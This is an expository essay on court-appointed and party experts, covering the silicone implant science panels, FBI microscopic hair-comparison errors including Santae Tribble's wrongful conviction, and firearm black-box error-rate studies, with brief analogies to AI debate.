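In 1994 one manufacturer suggested a national panel to Judge Pointer, who declined. Two years later the plaintiffs asked for one. They feared that local judges would exclude their experts one after another, and one of their lawyers called the panel "our last chance to keep the right to jury trials alive". This time the manufacturers objected, but Pointer appointed the panel under Rule 706.

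Six people spent months finding four scientists for the judge, and spoke to hundreds of candidates and contacts. They wanted active researchers with no significant ties to the manufacturers, and they ruled out anyone who had studied the effects of implants or taken a public position on them. Many toxicologists had worked for the manufacturers. One candidate said by telephone that he had no conflicts of interest, then refused to sign a form confirming it, because a manufacturer had paid him a five-figure sum to testify six months earlier. The selectors gave great weight to candidates recommended by people on different sides of the dispute, which was a sensible test because they could apply it without understanding immunology.

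Everyone they chose had turned the job down at least once. The members were the immunologist Betty Diamond, the epidemiologist Barbara Hulka, the toxicologist Nancy Kerkvliet and the rheumatologist Peter Tugwell. Pointer asked them to what extent existing research reliably supported the conclusion that implants cause or worsen the diseases. He also asked whether colleagues would regard it as legitimate for other qualified scientists to disagree with their answer.

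The parties sent the panel more than 2,000 documents. In November 1998 its four members reported finding no reliable scientific basis for the claims. Hulka found no association between implants and any of the connective-tissue diseases, singly or combined. Kerkvliet concluded that most of the animal data showed no effect of silicone on the incidence or severity of autoimmune disease. Diamond and Tugwell found serious weaknesses in many of the studies. Some relied on women's unverified reports of their own symptoms, or did not establish whether the symptoms began before or after the implant.

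A plaintiffs' lawyer objected that Pointer had told the scientists to use their own fields' standard of proof, which is stricter than "more likely than not". The objection has some merit, because a panel can find no reliable basis for saying that implants cause lupus without finding that they probably don't. But the plaintiffs had the burden of proof, so they needed positive evidence under either standard.

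Hooper and colleagues judged both panels' reports to be of very high quality and consistent with later independent reviews, including one by the Institute of Medicine in 1999. In 2018, Coroneos and colleagues reported higher rates of some connective-tissue diseases among women with silicone implants than in the general population, and the Food and Drug Administration disputed their conclusions.

The panel's work took three years and cost about $940,000. Lawyers to represent the scientists cost another $1.16 million. The total comes to about $78 for each of the 27,000 lawsuits, compared with nearly $1,100 for each of Jones's 70. An expensive panel can therefore be good value when thousands of cases depend on the same general claim, but few disputes are like that.

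### Cross-examining the neutral experts

Jones had not planned to let the lawyers question his advisers. After the plaintiffs objected, he held a short hearing limited to the scientific basis of the reports. Pointer's panel members faced much more questioning. In February 1999, each side could question each scientist for up to three hours, with the questions submitted in advance. In April, the scientists testified on video for eight days so that courts around the country could play the recording at trial.

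Some of the scientists were shocked when the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for their drafts and private notes. Pointer protected some of the notes but ruled that the panel's work was generally open to inquiry. One member complained that "science was not served by this adversarial proceeding".

But the questioning revealed a possible conflict of interest that the screening had missed. One panel member had raised money from manufacturers for a conference unrelated to implants, and had disclosed $5,000 from one company but not $500 from another. The member had also accepted $750 for attending a half-day conference. The plaintiffs asked Pointer to remove the panel and withdraw its report. He refused, finding the member's work unbiased and the instructions on such contacts ambiguous, but he let the lawyers cross-examine on the matter at length. He wrote of a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who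 criticise the research and take questions about motive as an insult, and litigators, who look for motives everywhere.

The payments were small and do not show that the science was wrong, but they were found only because an opponent had a reason to look. The lawyers would have had little chance to discover a similar tie for one of the Oregon advisers.

The video mattered less than Pointer had expected. Editors were still working on it in March 2001, after most of the cases had settled. The written report had more effect. It removed most of the value that claims of disease throughout the body had in settlement talks. In one federal case, the judge did not let the jury hear the panel's findings. The jury decided for the plaintiff, but the judge overturned a $10 million award because he found no reliable scientific basis for it.

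### Why judges rarely appoint their own experts

In 1988 the Federal Judicial Center sent a questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) reports that 431 replied, and only 86 of them, or 20 percent, had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706. About half of those had done so just once. Yet 87 percent of the judges who answered a second question thought such experts could be helpful in at least some cases.

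The researchers then asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Fifty saw an appointment as an extraordinary step for unusual cases, and 39 cited respect for the adversarial system. Fewer mentioned the difficulty of finding a neutral expert, the problem of payment, or learning too late that they needed help. Appointments were still uncommon decades later. In *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013), Sidak, who had served as the court's economist in a patent case, called them a solution "rarely employed".

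One judge in the survey described a case in which leading experts disagreed bitterly about whether a proposed school for children with disabilities would stand on an earthquake fault. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs had not met their burden of proof, but the defendants had refused them access to the site for tests that might have settled the question. He reopened the case and appointed a neutral expert, who recommended tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed construction. The expert helped by getting the site tested, which further argument could not have done.

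Most disputes offer no such test, so much depends on who chooses the neutral expert. Several judges doubted that truly neutral experts exist, and one said that a judge is no better placed than the parties to recognise one. The same doubt would apply to whoever built an AI system appointed to the role. Conflict-of-interest forms help, as does letting the parties object to candidates. Outside bodies can also suggest names, and the National Research Council's *The Age of Expert Testimony* (2002) describes two services that do this, one run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the other by a centre at Duke University.

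A scientist with no financial ties can still belong to one side of a scientific dispute. If a field has two schools of thought, a single appointee may present one of them with the court's authority, and jurors may not realise that the other exists. Pointer tried to prevent this by asking about legitimate disagreement. But he asked the same four people whose conclusions were at issue, and scientists may underestimate how reasonable their critics are. One panel member would have preferred two experts from each discipline, which would have given some protection but perhaps doubled the cost. The parties' own experts can also describe the rival school if the judge admits their testimony.

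Critics also worry that judges and juries do whatever the court's expert tells them. One judge told Cecil and Willging that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case". Of 58 judges who described how their cases ended, 51 reported an outcome consistent with the expert's advice and two reported an inconsistent one. In one group of injury claims, a court-appointed doctor examined every worker, and the juries followed the doctor's findings each time, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the company.

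We can't tell from these figures whether courts deferred too much or the experts were right. Twenty-one of the 51 judges added that the expert's opinion had not been the only factor, or even the most important one, and Jones overrode Greenlick in Oregon. Some judges don't tell the jury that the court appointed the expert, or they warn jurors not to give the testimony extra weight. But Hand wanted jurors to defer on general propositions, because he thought they couldn't judge these for themselves. On his view, deference does harm when the expert is badly chosen or when the expert is also allowed to decide the rest of the case.

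### Experts who testify together

Courts in Australia and England have developed a procedure called concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing", that keeps the parties' own experts but changes how they give evidence. Australian tribunals were using forms of it by the 1970s, and England added it to its civil procedure rules in 2013 after a pilot in Manchester.

Each expert first writes a report. The court then has the opposing experts meet, usually without lawyers, and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. In England, what the experts said at this meeting cannot be mentioned at trial unless both parties agree, so an expert can concede a point without having the conversation quoted in court. English courts can order a joint statement whether or not the experts will later testify together.

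At a concurrent hearing, the experts testify together. The judge takes the disputed points in turn and asks each expert for a view. The experts can comment on each other's answers and, with the judge's permission, question each other, before the lawyers ask their own questions. For example, two epidemiologists might agree that a study found a relative risk of 1.3 but disagree about whether the women without implants were a fair comparison group. In an ordinary trial, the judge might hear the second expert's criticism days after the first finished testifying. At a concurrent hearing, the first expert can respond immediately, and the judge can ask what evidence would settle the point.

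The procedure relies partly on experts being more careful in front of someone who can spot a bad argument. In the implant litigation, one of the manufacturers' lawyers thought the parties' experts made admissions to Pointer's panel that they would not normally have made to lawyers. His side benefited, but the explanation is plausible.

Evaluations of concurrent evidence have been favourable but limited. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, studied its own use of the method in 2005, and the legal scholar Hazel Genn reported on the Manchester pilot in 2012, after only a small number of cases. Participants generally thought the method made the issues clearer, and judges in Manchester thought it saved time. Neither evaluation could measure how often the method led to the right answer, because nobody had an independent record of the right answers.

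The method also has weaknesses. A confident expert may dominate a hesitant one who is right, and two experts trained in the same tradition may agree on a mistake. Lawyers may find it harder to pursue a long line of questions when another expert can interrupt with an explanation. The method works more easily before a judge sitting alone, as in most English civil trials, than before a jury, because the judge has to study the joint statement and lead the discussion.

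## The FBI hair cases and the limits of cross-examination

Judges rarely appoint their own experts, so the usual check on a party's expert is cross-examination. For decades, it did little to correct errors in FBI testimony about hair. Santae Tribble, a 17-year-old in Washington, D.C., was one of the people harmed.

Early on July 26, 1978, a robber shot taxi driver John McCormick on the porch of his home. McCormick's wife saw a man in a stocking mask through the window but could not identify him. A police dog found a stocking a block away, and the FBI laboratory reported that a hair inside it matched Tribble's. Otherwise the prosecution relied on two informants and a revolver that had disappeared. *For D.C. man, 28 years lost* (Hsu, 2012) tells the story partly from the trial transcript.

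At the trial in January 1980, an FBI analyst told the jury that the hairs matched "in all microscopic characteristics". He said he had seen hairs from two people share the same characteristics "only on very rare occasions", as Garrett's *Bad Hair* (2016) recounts. In his closing argument, the prosecutor said there was "one chance, perhaps for all we know, in 10 million" that the hair was someone else's. Nobody had data on how many people's hair would look the same, so he had no basis for saying one in 10 million rather than one in ten.

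Tribble testified that he had nothing to do with the crime. His brother, his girlfriend and a houseguest said he had spent the night at his mother's apartment in Maryland. The defence could point out that a hair match is not certain, but it had no figure to counter the prosecutor's. After about two hours, the jurors asked which stocking the police had found at the end of the alley. They convicted him forty minutes after learning that it was the one with the hair. They acquitted him of a second murder, in which the killer had used the same gun but there was no hair evidence.

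One of the jurors, Susan Dankoff, described her reasoning in GBH's *What Happens After Jurors Get It Wrong* (2012). She remembered the prosecution admitting it did not know for certain, but the numbers made it "virtually certain that it was his hair". She then considered the alibi and decided Tribble's family might be covering for him. Her memory was more than 30 years old, but if it is right, the hair evidence also led her to disbelieve witnesses who were telling the truth.

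In 2009 Tribble read that DNA testing had cleared Donald Gates, another Washington man convicted partly on an FBI hair match. He called Gates's lawyer, Sandra Levick of the city's Public Defender Service, who asked a court to order the evidence retested. In January 2012 a private laboratory reported that none of the 13 hairs in the stocking was Tribble's. They came from three other people and a dog. A judge later found "clear and convincing evidence" of his innocence, according to NBC4 Washington's *D.C. Man's Murder Conviction Officially Overturned*. By then he had served 25 years in prison, and three more for violating his parole.

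### What an examiner could learn from a hair

A hair examiner typically took about 50 hairs from a suspect and compared them with the crime-scene hair under a microscope, checking more than 20 characteristics. In *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, a report for the National Registry of Exonerations, Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023) explain that an examiner could call the crime-scene hair consistent with the suspect's if its features fell within the range found across the whole sample, even if no single hair matched it in every respect. This made matches easier to find.

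Hairs from one head differ, and hairs from different heads can look alike, so a match means little unless someone knows how many other people would also match. In a city of 600,000, features shared by one person in 100 would fit 6,000 people, and those shared by one in 100,000 would fit six. Both matches could look equally convincing under a microscope, and examiners had no survey of how common the features were. By 1976 Barry Gaudette, a prominent researcher in the field, had accepted that an examiner should say only that a person could be the source of a hair.

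Mitochondrial DNA eventually provided an independent check. People inherit it from their mothers, and laboratories can recover it from a hair without its root. In 2002 Houck and Budowle's *Correlation of Microscopic and Mitochondrial DNA Hair Comparisons* reported on 80 hairs from FBI casework that examiners had matched to someone. Nine of them, or 11 percent, had come from somebody else. Police had usually chosen their suspects on other grounds, so some of the other 71 matches may have been right because the police had the right suspect, which would not show that the method works.

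### The joint review

A different FBI examiner had testified against each of Tribble, Gates and a third man, and their exonerations led to a review of the laboratory's old cases. The FBI and the Justice Department carried it out with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). In 2012 the four organisations agreed on what conclusions hair comparison could support. They looked for convictions, mostly from before 2000, in which hair had linked the defendant to the crime and nobody had tested its DNA.

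NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* announced the first results in April 2015. The FBI had identified nearly 3,000 cases to review and had reviewed about 500. In 268 of these, an examiner had given testimony that incriminated the defendant at trial, and in 257 of the 268, or 96 percent, the testimony contained at least one erroneous statement. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or in a laboratory report. Courts had sentenced defendants to death in at least 35 of the trials, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those. Nine of the defendants in those 33 trials had already been executed, and five had died on death row of other causes.

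The reviewers looked for three kinds of error:

- **Naming one person as the source.** The examiner stated or implied that the hair came from a particular person and nobody else.
- **Giving odds without data.** The examiner attached a probability to the match or called such matches rare. In a California trial in 1990, an examiner from outside the FBI multiplied odds of 1 in 2,700 for one hair by 1 in 48 for another and told the jury that the chance of both was 1 in 129,600. Almost 20 years later he said he no longer considered the figures scientifically valid.
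- **Using a career as a statistic.** The examiner cited how many hairs they had examined and how seldom two people's hairs had looked alike. But an examiner compares a few samples in each case, not every hair with every other, and before DNA testing had little chance of finding out that a match was false.

One such statement was enough for a transcript to count as erroneous, even if the examiner had said elsewhere that hair comparison cannot identify anyone. The 96 percent figure may therefore make the problem sound worse than it was, but few of the examiners seem to have made only one error. By 2018 the reviewers had found more than 2,000 errors in 450 of 484 transcripts.

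An error here means that the examiner overstated the evidence, whether or not the hair was the defendant's. The reviewers counted an error if an examiner said that a hair could only be the defendant's, even if it was his, but not if an examiner said that a hair was "consistent with" the defendant's, even if it was someone else's. The 96 percent figure therefore does not measure how often the hair came from the wrong person.

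Outsiders can't check the reviewers' coding either, because the FBI has not published the transcripts, the case names or a full account of its method. Cole and colleagues had to reconstruct the coding rules from documents released under freedom of information law and from people who knew the project.

### Modest testimony and wrongful convictions

Cole and colleagues counted at least 129 people whom hair comparison had helped to convict and whom courts later exonerated. They analysed 125 of these cases. FBI examiners had testified in only 19, and state or local examiners in the rest. In 99 of the non-FBI cases, an examiner had linked a hair to the crime. Applying the FBI's categories as best they could, Cole and colleagues found overstatements in 39 of those 99. In the other 60, the examiner had used language that the FBI reviewers would have called appropriate.

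In Steven Avery's 1985 rape trial, a state examiner called a hair found on his shirt "similar" to the victim's. She conceded that she could say only that it was "not impossible" that the hairs had the same source. Taken literally, this is almost no evidence. The jury convicted Avery, and DNA testing later excluded him as the rapist.

Cole and colleagues conclude that appropriate testimony may have been as damaging as the erroneous kind. Their sample can't establish this on its own because it contains no acquittals, so it would miss any defendants whom careful wording saved from conviction. They also compare it with a Texas commission's review of 58 transcripts from convictions in which hair evidence had implicated the defendant. The commission found overstatements in 25 of them, or 43 percent. If overstatement were much more likely than appropriate testimony to convict innocent people, it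 should be more common among the exonerations than among convictions generally, but the two shares are nearly equal. The samples are small and come from different places, so there could still be a moderate difference.

### What happened under questioning

A lawyer cross-examining a hair examiner could usually get the examiner to concede that the hair might have come from someone else. The useful next question was how many other people it might have come from, and the examiner had no answer. Prosecutors then used their second turn at questioning to counter the concession. In Michael Blair's Texas murder trial in 1994, the examiner agreed that he could not attribute the hairs to anyone with certainty. The prosecutor asked whether a particular hair was Blair's or that of "someone with those exact same characteristics", and the examiner said yes. That answer would be true of any match, however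 common those characteristics were, but jurors could easily take it to mean that people who shared them were very rare.

Questioning sometimes made the testimony against a defendant stronger. In 1989 Dorothy Menges testified at Drew Whitley's murder trial in Pennsylvania about very short hair fragments. She first said they were too small for her to call microscopically consistent with Whitley's facial hair. The defence lawyer pressed her to commit herself, and the judge stepped in to ask whether the hairs were consistent or not. After several evasive answers, she said they were. The judge then asked whether she could limit the number of people they might have come from. She replied, just before leaving the stand, that in her opinion they came from one individual. She may have meant only that the fragments all came from the same person, but the jury could have understood her to mean Whitley.

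Examiners also overstated more often in court than in their reports. The FBI reviewers found errors in 93 percent of trial transcripts but in only 50 percent of the 1,729 laboratory reports they read. Cole and colleagues think the most likely reason is a desire to win the trial. Length probably explains part of the gap, since a report might be only a few lines long and a single error was enough to count a document as flawed. The reports may also have come from different cases, many of which probably ended in guilty pleas. But in at least one case, the same examiner went further at trial than in his report. Myron Scholberg wrote that a hair was like the victim's and could have come from her. At the trial of Emerson Stevens, he repeated this and added that the hair had "a unique pattern".

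### Why defence lawyers didn't expose the problem

Many defence lawyers never challenged the overstatements. *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (Garrett and Neufeld, 2009) covers many kinds of forensic evidence from the trials of people whom DNA later cleared. The testimony was invalid in 60 percent of the 137 cases in which a forensic analyst had testified, according to *New Study on Forensics and Wrongful Conviction* from the Innocence Project, which Neufeld co-directs. Defence lawyers rarely questioned the analysts about the invalid part. Only 19 of the defendants had their own expert, and Garrett told the University of Virginia that courts routinely refused to pay for one.

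Even a defence expert could fail to persuade a jury. At Omar Saunders's 1988 murder trial in Chicago, a well-known microscopist testified that Saunders was unlikely to be the source of a hair that the state's examiner had called similar to his. At a 1982 murder trial, also in Chicago, an anatomy professor used an electron microscope and X-ray analysis to exclude Steven Linscott, though other experts dispute that these techniques are suitable for hair. The juries convicted both men, and both were later exonerated.

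Over 25 years, the FBI also taught several hundred state and local examiners in two-week courses that used some of the same flawed language. Cole and colleagues could confirm that the examiner had attended FBI training in 15 non-FBI exoneration cases. In those cases, 80 percent of the testimony was erroneous, about twice the rate for non-FBI cases overall. A lawyer who sought a second opinion might well have found an examiner who had learned to describe matches the same way.

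Judges could have excluded the evidence, but most followed earlier rulings that admitted it. In 1995 a federal judge in Oklahoma, reviewing Ron Williamson's murder conviction, ruled hair testimony inadmissible even though the examiner had said only that the hairs "could have the same source". The appeals court held that the judge had applied the wrong legal standard and called for a state hearing on hair comparison, which never took place because DNA testing cleared Williamson first. Other courts kept admitting hair comparisons. In *Johnson v. Commonwealth* (1999), Kentucky's Supreme Court let trial judges treat the method as reliable without a hearing, largely because courts had accepted it for so long, although those courts had not tested it either.

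A well-funded defence could achieve more. When an FBI examiner tried to use the word "match" at O.J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, the judge barred it, and the head of the FBI's hair unit told his examiners to stop using the word. Neither step produced the missing data on how common a match was.

### The National Academy of Sciences report

In February 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, the first broad scientific review of American crime laboratories' methods. The committee found that only DNA analysis had been "rigorously shown" to connect evidence to a specific person consistently and with a high degree of certainty (quoted in the Great North Innocence Project's *Defining the problem*). On hair, it found no accepted statistics on how often particular characteristics occur in the population, and no scientific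 support for identifying whose hair it was by microscope alone.

The committee also doubted that trials could fix this. It wrote that the adversarial process for admitting and excluding scientific evidence is "not suited to the task of finding 'scientific truth'". Judges and lawyers lack scientific training, and they see one case at a time, under a deadline, with whatever experts the parties can afford. The committee wanted research on accuracy. It also wanted a new federal agency, independent of the police and prosecutors, to oversee the field, but Congress never created one.

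Four months later the majority in *Melendez-Diaz* cited the report's evidence of weak forensic science to support the right to cross-examine laboratory analysts, although the committee had found that trials were poor at detecting that weakness. Cross-examination can reveal that an analyst skipped a step or lied about a qualification, but it can't supply a population survey that nobody has carried out.

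### Experiments with mock jurors

McQuiston-Surrett and Saks, in *The Testimony of Forensic Identification Science* (2009), tested how judges and jurors understand this kind of testimony by giving them hair evidence in different wordings. Cole and colleagues report that calling the hairs a "match", which the FBI reviewers would count as an error, hurt the defence no more than calling them "similar in all microscopic characteristics", which the reviewers would allow. The participants also found verbal descriptions more persuasive than numbers. This suggests that the analyst's words alone might have been enough, although Dankoff remembered the numbers as decisive.

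Jurors also have trouble spotting a flawed study without help. For *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (2009), McAuliff, Kovera and Nuñez had 248 people eligible for jury service read about a child abuse trial. A defence expert described his own study of witness memory, which was either sound or had one of the three flaws in the title. Only the missing control group led participants to rate the evidence lower than in the sound version.

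In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008), Levett and Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors recognise bad research. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either good or bad research. In some versions a prosecution expert replied, and in some of those the expert explained what was wrong with the research methods. Jurors who read a reply convicted more often, whether the defence expert's research was good or bad. The opposing expert had made them more sceptical of experts in general. A debate judge who reacted this way would discount both sound and unsound evidence whenever the other system objected.

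Cross-examination has done better in some experiments. In *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (2015), Austin and Kovera reported that jurors became better at telling a sound study from one without a control group when the lawyer's questions explained the problem. In a 2019 study by Thompson and Scurich, jurors at a county courthouse considered a case that depended on a bite-mark expert. They were less likely to convict when the expert admitted under cross-examination that his conclusion was subjective, or that he had known facts about the case that could have biased him.

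In both experiments the researchers wrote the questions, so the imaginary lawyer knew what was wrong with the evidence and the witness admitted it. Tribble's jury might have responded to a similar admission that nobody knew how rare a match was. But his lawyer would have needed to know in 1980 that the data did not exist, and the analyst would have had to say so plainly. Two former chiefs of the FBI's hair unit later said they had not been properly trained to say how often different people's hairs appear to match.

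### Notifying the defendants

After the 2015 announcement, the Justice Department worked with the defence groups to tell defendants' lawyers about the errors, and NACDL tried to find a volunteer lawyer for everyone affected. The FBI offered free DNA tests if a court ordered them or a prosecutor asked for them. In federal cases, the department promised not to argue that a defendant had missed a deadline or should have raised the issue earlier. But examiners had given most of the testimony in state courts, where prosecutors could still make those arguments. By 2023 no more than 17 states appeared to have begun reviews of their own examiners, and none had published its results.

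Even a federal defendant had to show that the hair testimony mattered to the verdict. In 2015 the government told John Milton Ausby, who had been convicted of a rape and murder in the early 1970s, that the hair testimony at his trial was false and misleading. It conceded that it "knew or should have known" this at the time, according to the trial court's later opinion in *United States v. Ausby*, but still defended the conviction. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Ausby because the hair was the main evidence against his account of events, according to Chappell's *DC Circuit Holds Expert's False Testimony Material*. Ausby died before he could be exonerated.

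The same court later overturned Dennis Butler's nearly 50-year-old murder conviction. The government argued that two other witnesses had been enough to convict him. The judges answered that those witnesses were shaky and that the hair evidence had given them "powerful corroboration", according to Criminal Legal News' *DC Circuit Reverses Nearly 50-Year-Old Murder Conviction Over Faulty Hair Evidence*. Dankoff had described the same effect in explaining why she rejected Tribble's alibi.

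Tribble sued the city under a law that compensates people for unjust imprisonment, and in 2016 a court awarded him $13.2 million (Enserink, 2016, *Evidence on trial*). He died in 2020, aged 59.

### The laboratory's own failures

The FBI had received warnings long before Tribble's exoneration. At a conference it hosted in 1985, the forensic scientist Peter DeForest complained that examiners wrote in their reports that two hairs could share an origin, then told juries that in thousands of examinations they had never seen two people's hairs look alike. He called this "very misleading". A committee at the conference proposed standard wording for reports and testimony, but the FBI laboratory adopted no formal guidance. The FBI would now consider some of the proposed wording overstated.

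In 1996 the Justice Department set up a task force to look into FBI examiners who had been criticised, including Michael Malone, who had testified against Gates. The department's Inspector General (2014), in *An Assessment of the 1996 Department of Justice Task Force Review of the FBI Laboratory*, found serious failures in the task force's work. Texas executed one defendant, Benjamin Boyle, before the task force had reviewed his case, and an independent scientist later found the laboratory's analysis unsupportable. In 1999 an outside analyst compared Malone's testimony in another case with his handwritten laboratory notes. The testimony agreed with his official report but not with the notes, so a defence lawyer who had only the report would have found nothing wrong.

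The FBI commissioned a consulting firm, ABS Group, to find out why the errors had gone on for so long. In its 2018 analysis, the firm mainly blamed weak leadership and overconfident managers. Examiners kept limited records, had too much freedom over what they said in court, and thought of themselves as detectives rather than impartial scientists. Nobody in the unit was expected to question a colleague's testimony.

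A laboratory can find such problems itself by reading its examiners' testimony, but it has to get the transcripts first. GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, checked how the FBI had done this for its chemistry and trace evidence unit. Between 2011 and 2015, the laboratory failed to obtain transcripts for 78 of the unit's 164 testimonies, because it had trouble locating them or the courts did not respond. GAO's auditors then looked for the missing 78 and obtained 36.

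## Firearm comparison and measured error rates

Like hair examiners, firearms examiners compare small marks under a microscope, and for most of the past century they could not say how often they were wrong. Researchers have since given hundreds of examiners bullets and cartridge cases from known guns and counted their mistakes. The results helped decide a murder appeal in Maryland in 2023.

In *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, Maryland's chief justice, Fader (2023), recounts that police found Ivan Aguirre-Herrera shot dead in August 2012 in the house he shared with Abruquah. They recovered four bullets and two fragments. Abruquah told them he kept a Glock pistol and a Taurus revolver in the basement ceiling. At his second trial, the police firearms examiner Scott McVeigh told the jury that the Taurus had fired all four bullets and one of the fragments.

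### How an examiner decides

A gun barrel has spiral grooves that make the bullet spin. An examiner first checks class characteristics, such as the number of grooves and the direction of the twist, which the manufacturer chose for the whole model. These ruled out the Glock. McVeigh then fired two rounds from the Taurus and compared them with the crime-scene bullets under a microscope that shows two objects side by side. He looked for individual characteristics, the fine scratches that come from random imperfections in one barrel.

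Guns made with the same tool at about the same time can also share marks, called subclass characteristics. An examiner who mistakes these for individual characteristics may identify the wrong gun from the same batch. In 2007 Gene Rivera reported "alarming similarities" between the marks from two Smith & Wesson pistols that had gone to the same retailer on the same day. McVeigh said trained examiners guard against this mistake, but no published standard explains how to tell the two kinds of mark apart.

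McVeigh followed the method of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE). The method allows an identification when the marks are in "sufficient agreement", which means that the examiner considers it a practical impossibility that another gun made them. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) called this circular in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). When PCAST raised the problem, the FBI laboratory defined practical impossibility as the certainty that comes from sufficient agreement, which is also circular. McVeigh could not give the smallest number of matching marks he had ever relied on.

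A juror could look through the microscope and see that the lines on two bullets agree. But the juror would not know how closely bullets from different guns can resemble each other, and so could not tell how much the agreement means. As with hair comparison, examiners don't reliably learn this from years of casework either.

Courts accepted firearm comparison before anyone had tested it properly. Saks notes that the judge who wrote the 1923 *Frye* opinion also wrote a decision, signed the same day, that let an expert link a bullet to a defendant's pistol. The judge did not mention *Frye*'s requirement of general acceptance in that decision, although the technique was new and another court had recently rejected it. By 2014, American laboratories were completing more than 142,000 firearm and toolmark examinations a year, according to *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*.

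### The examiner as a black box

PCAST proposed that courts ask how often examiners get the answer right instead of trying to follow their reasoning. Researchers can measure this with a black-box study, in which many examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know. Under *Daubert*, judges were already supposed to consider error rates, but they can do so only if someone has measured them. The same approach would work on an AI debater because it doesn't require access to anyone's reasoning.

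PCAST distinguished two things that a court needs to know:

- **Foundational validity** means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at levels that researchers have measured and that suit its intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner gives the same answer twice, and reproducible if different examiners agree.
- **Validity as applied** means that this examiner is able to use the method reliably and did so in this case. Showing it takes the examiner's own test results, and laboratory notes that other scientists can review.

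For example, DNA analysis of a sample from one person has foundational validity, but a laboratory that swaps two tubes will still name the wrong person.

Many earlier firearms studies used a closed-set design, which made examiners look more accurate than they were. Examiners might, for example, receive bullets from ten guns and match them to test bullets from the same ten guns. The right gun is always there, so an examiner can score perfectly by choosing the closest match each time. Each answer also narrows the choices for the rest, and the director of a military forensic laboratory compared the exercise to a Sudoku puzzle. In four such studies, examiners made only two false identifications in more than 10,000 answers.

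A study in Miami-Dade gave each examiner 15 samples, including two from a gun that was not in the set. On those two samples, examiners made four false identifications in 192 definite answers, or about 2 percent, which is roughly a hundred times the rate in the closed-set studies. Police investigating a shooting may also have the wrong gun, so the closed-set rate is a poor guide to casework.

### Counting the errors in one study

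PCAST found only one firearms study with a suitable design, completed in 2014 by the Ames Laboratory, a U.S. Department of Energy laboratory. Researchers fired 25 new Ruger pistols and collected the cartridge cases, the metal casings that hold the bullet and powder before firing. They sent 15 problems to each of 218 examiners. Each problem consisted of one questioned case and three cases from a single known gun, and the examiner had to decide whether that gun had also fired the questioned case. The known gun had fired it in five of the 15 problems, but the examiners did not know how many matches there were.

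The examiners gave 2,178 answers to problems where the guns were different. They correctly eliminated the known gun 1,421 times, called the comparison inconclusive 735 times and wrongly identified the gun 22 times. A wrong identification is a false positive, the kind of error most likely to help convict an innocent person. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers and divided 22 by the remaining 1,443 to get a false positive rate of 1.5 percent, or 1 in 66.

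A study can produce a low error rate by luck, so PCAST also calculated an upper 95 percent confidence bound. This is the highest true error rate at which a study would still have a 5 percent chance of finding so few errors. Here it was 2.2 percent, or 1 in 46. The bound matters most in small studies. Someone who answers all 25 questions correctly has an observed error rate of zero, but a person who errs one time in nine would also get a perfect score about one time in 20. PCAST wanted juries to hear both the observed rate and the bound.

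These figures are averages, and examiners differed widely. Five of the 218 made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Those five had about 50 different-gun problems between them and got about 40 percent wrong, while the other 213 made two such errors in more than 2,100 answers. Because a defendant needs to know which kind of examiner is testifying, PCAST wanted each examiner to take rigorous tests and disclose the results in court.

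PCAST decided that firearms analysis still fell short of foundational validity because one good study was not enough. The FBI and the Ames Laboratory responded with a larger one. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports how 173 examiners did on 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. The researchers made the test hard by using guns made one after another on the production line and steel-jacketed bullets, which pick up fewer marks. Errors were again concentrated among a few examiners, with 13 of them making almost half, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021).

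### The dispute over inconclusive answers

In the new study, examiners called 1,861 of 2,842 different-gun bullet comparisons inconclusive, or about 65 percent. The reported error rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers count these answers:

| Inconclusive answers | Ames Laboratory (2014), cartridge cases | Monson and colleagues, bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 22 of 1,443 (1.5%) | 20 of 981 (2.0%) |
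| Counted as correct | 22 of 2,178 (1.0%) | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) |
| Counted as errors | 757 of 2,178 (34.8%) | 1,881 of 2,842 (66.2%) |

Researchers almost always count "inconclusive" answers as correct, according to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022). They argue that some bullets don't carry enough marks to support a conclusion, and an examiner who says so has done the job properly. Some laboratories also forbid examiners to rule out a gun based on fine marks alone. This rule applied to 7 percent of the participants in the new study, who had to answer "inconclusive" even when they could see that the marks differed.

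Critics reply that an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to every question would get a perfect score. *The Neglected Error* (2024) cites the psychologist Nicholas Scurich's argument that these answers are not "a pass". At a hearing in Abruquah's case, the law school dean David Faigman counted every inconclusive answer as an error, even for bullets from the same gun. He compared the resulting 53 percent error rate for bullets to flipping a coin. But the examiners wrongly matched fewer than 1 percent of the bullets from different guns, while coin flips would have wrongly matched about half.

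PCAST leaves inconclusive answers out of the error rate because prosecutors mostly rely on definite ones. If a method produces 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false identifications in 1,000 tests, counting the inconclusive answers as correct gives an error rate of 1 percent, even though every definite answer was wrong.

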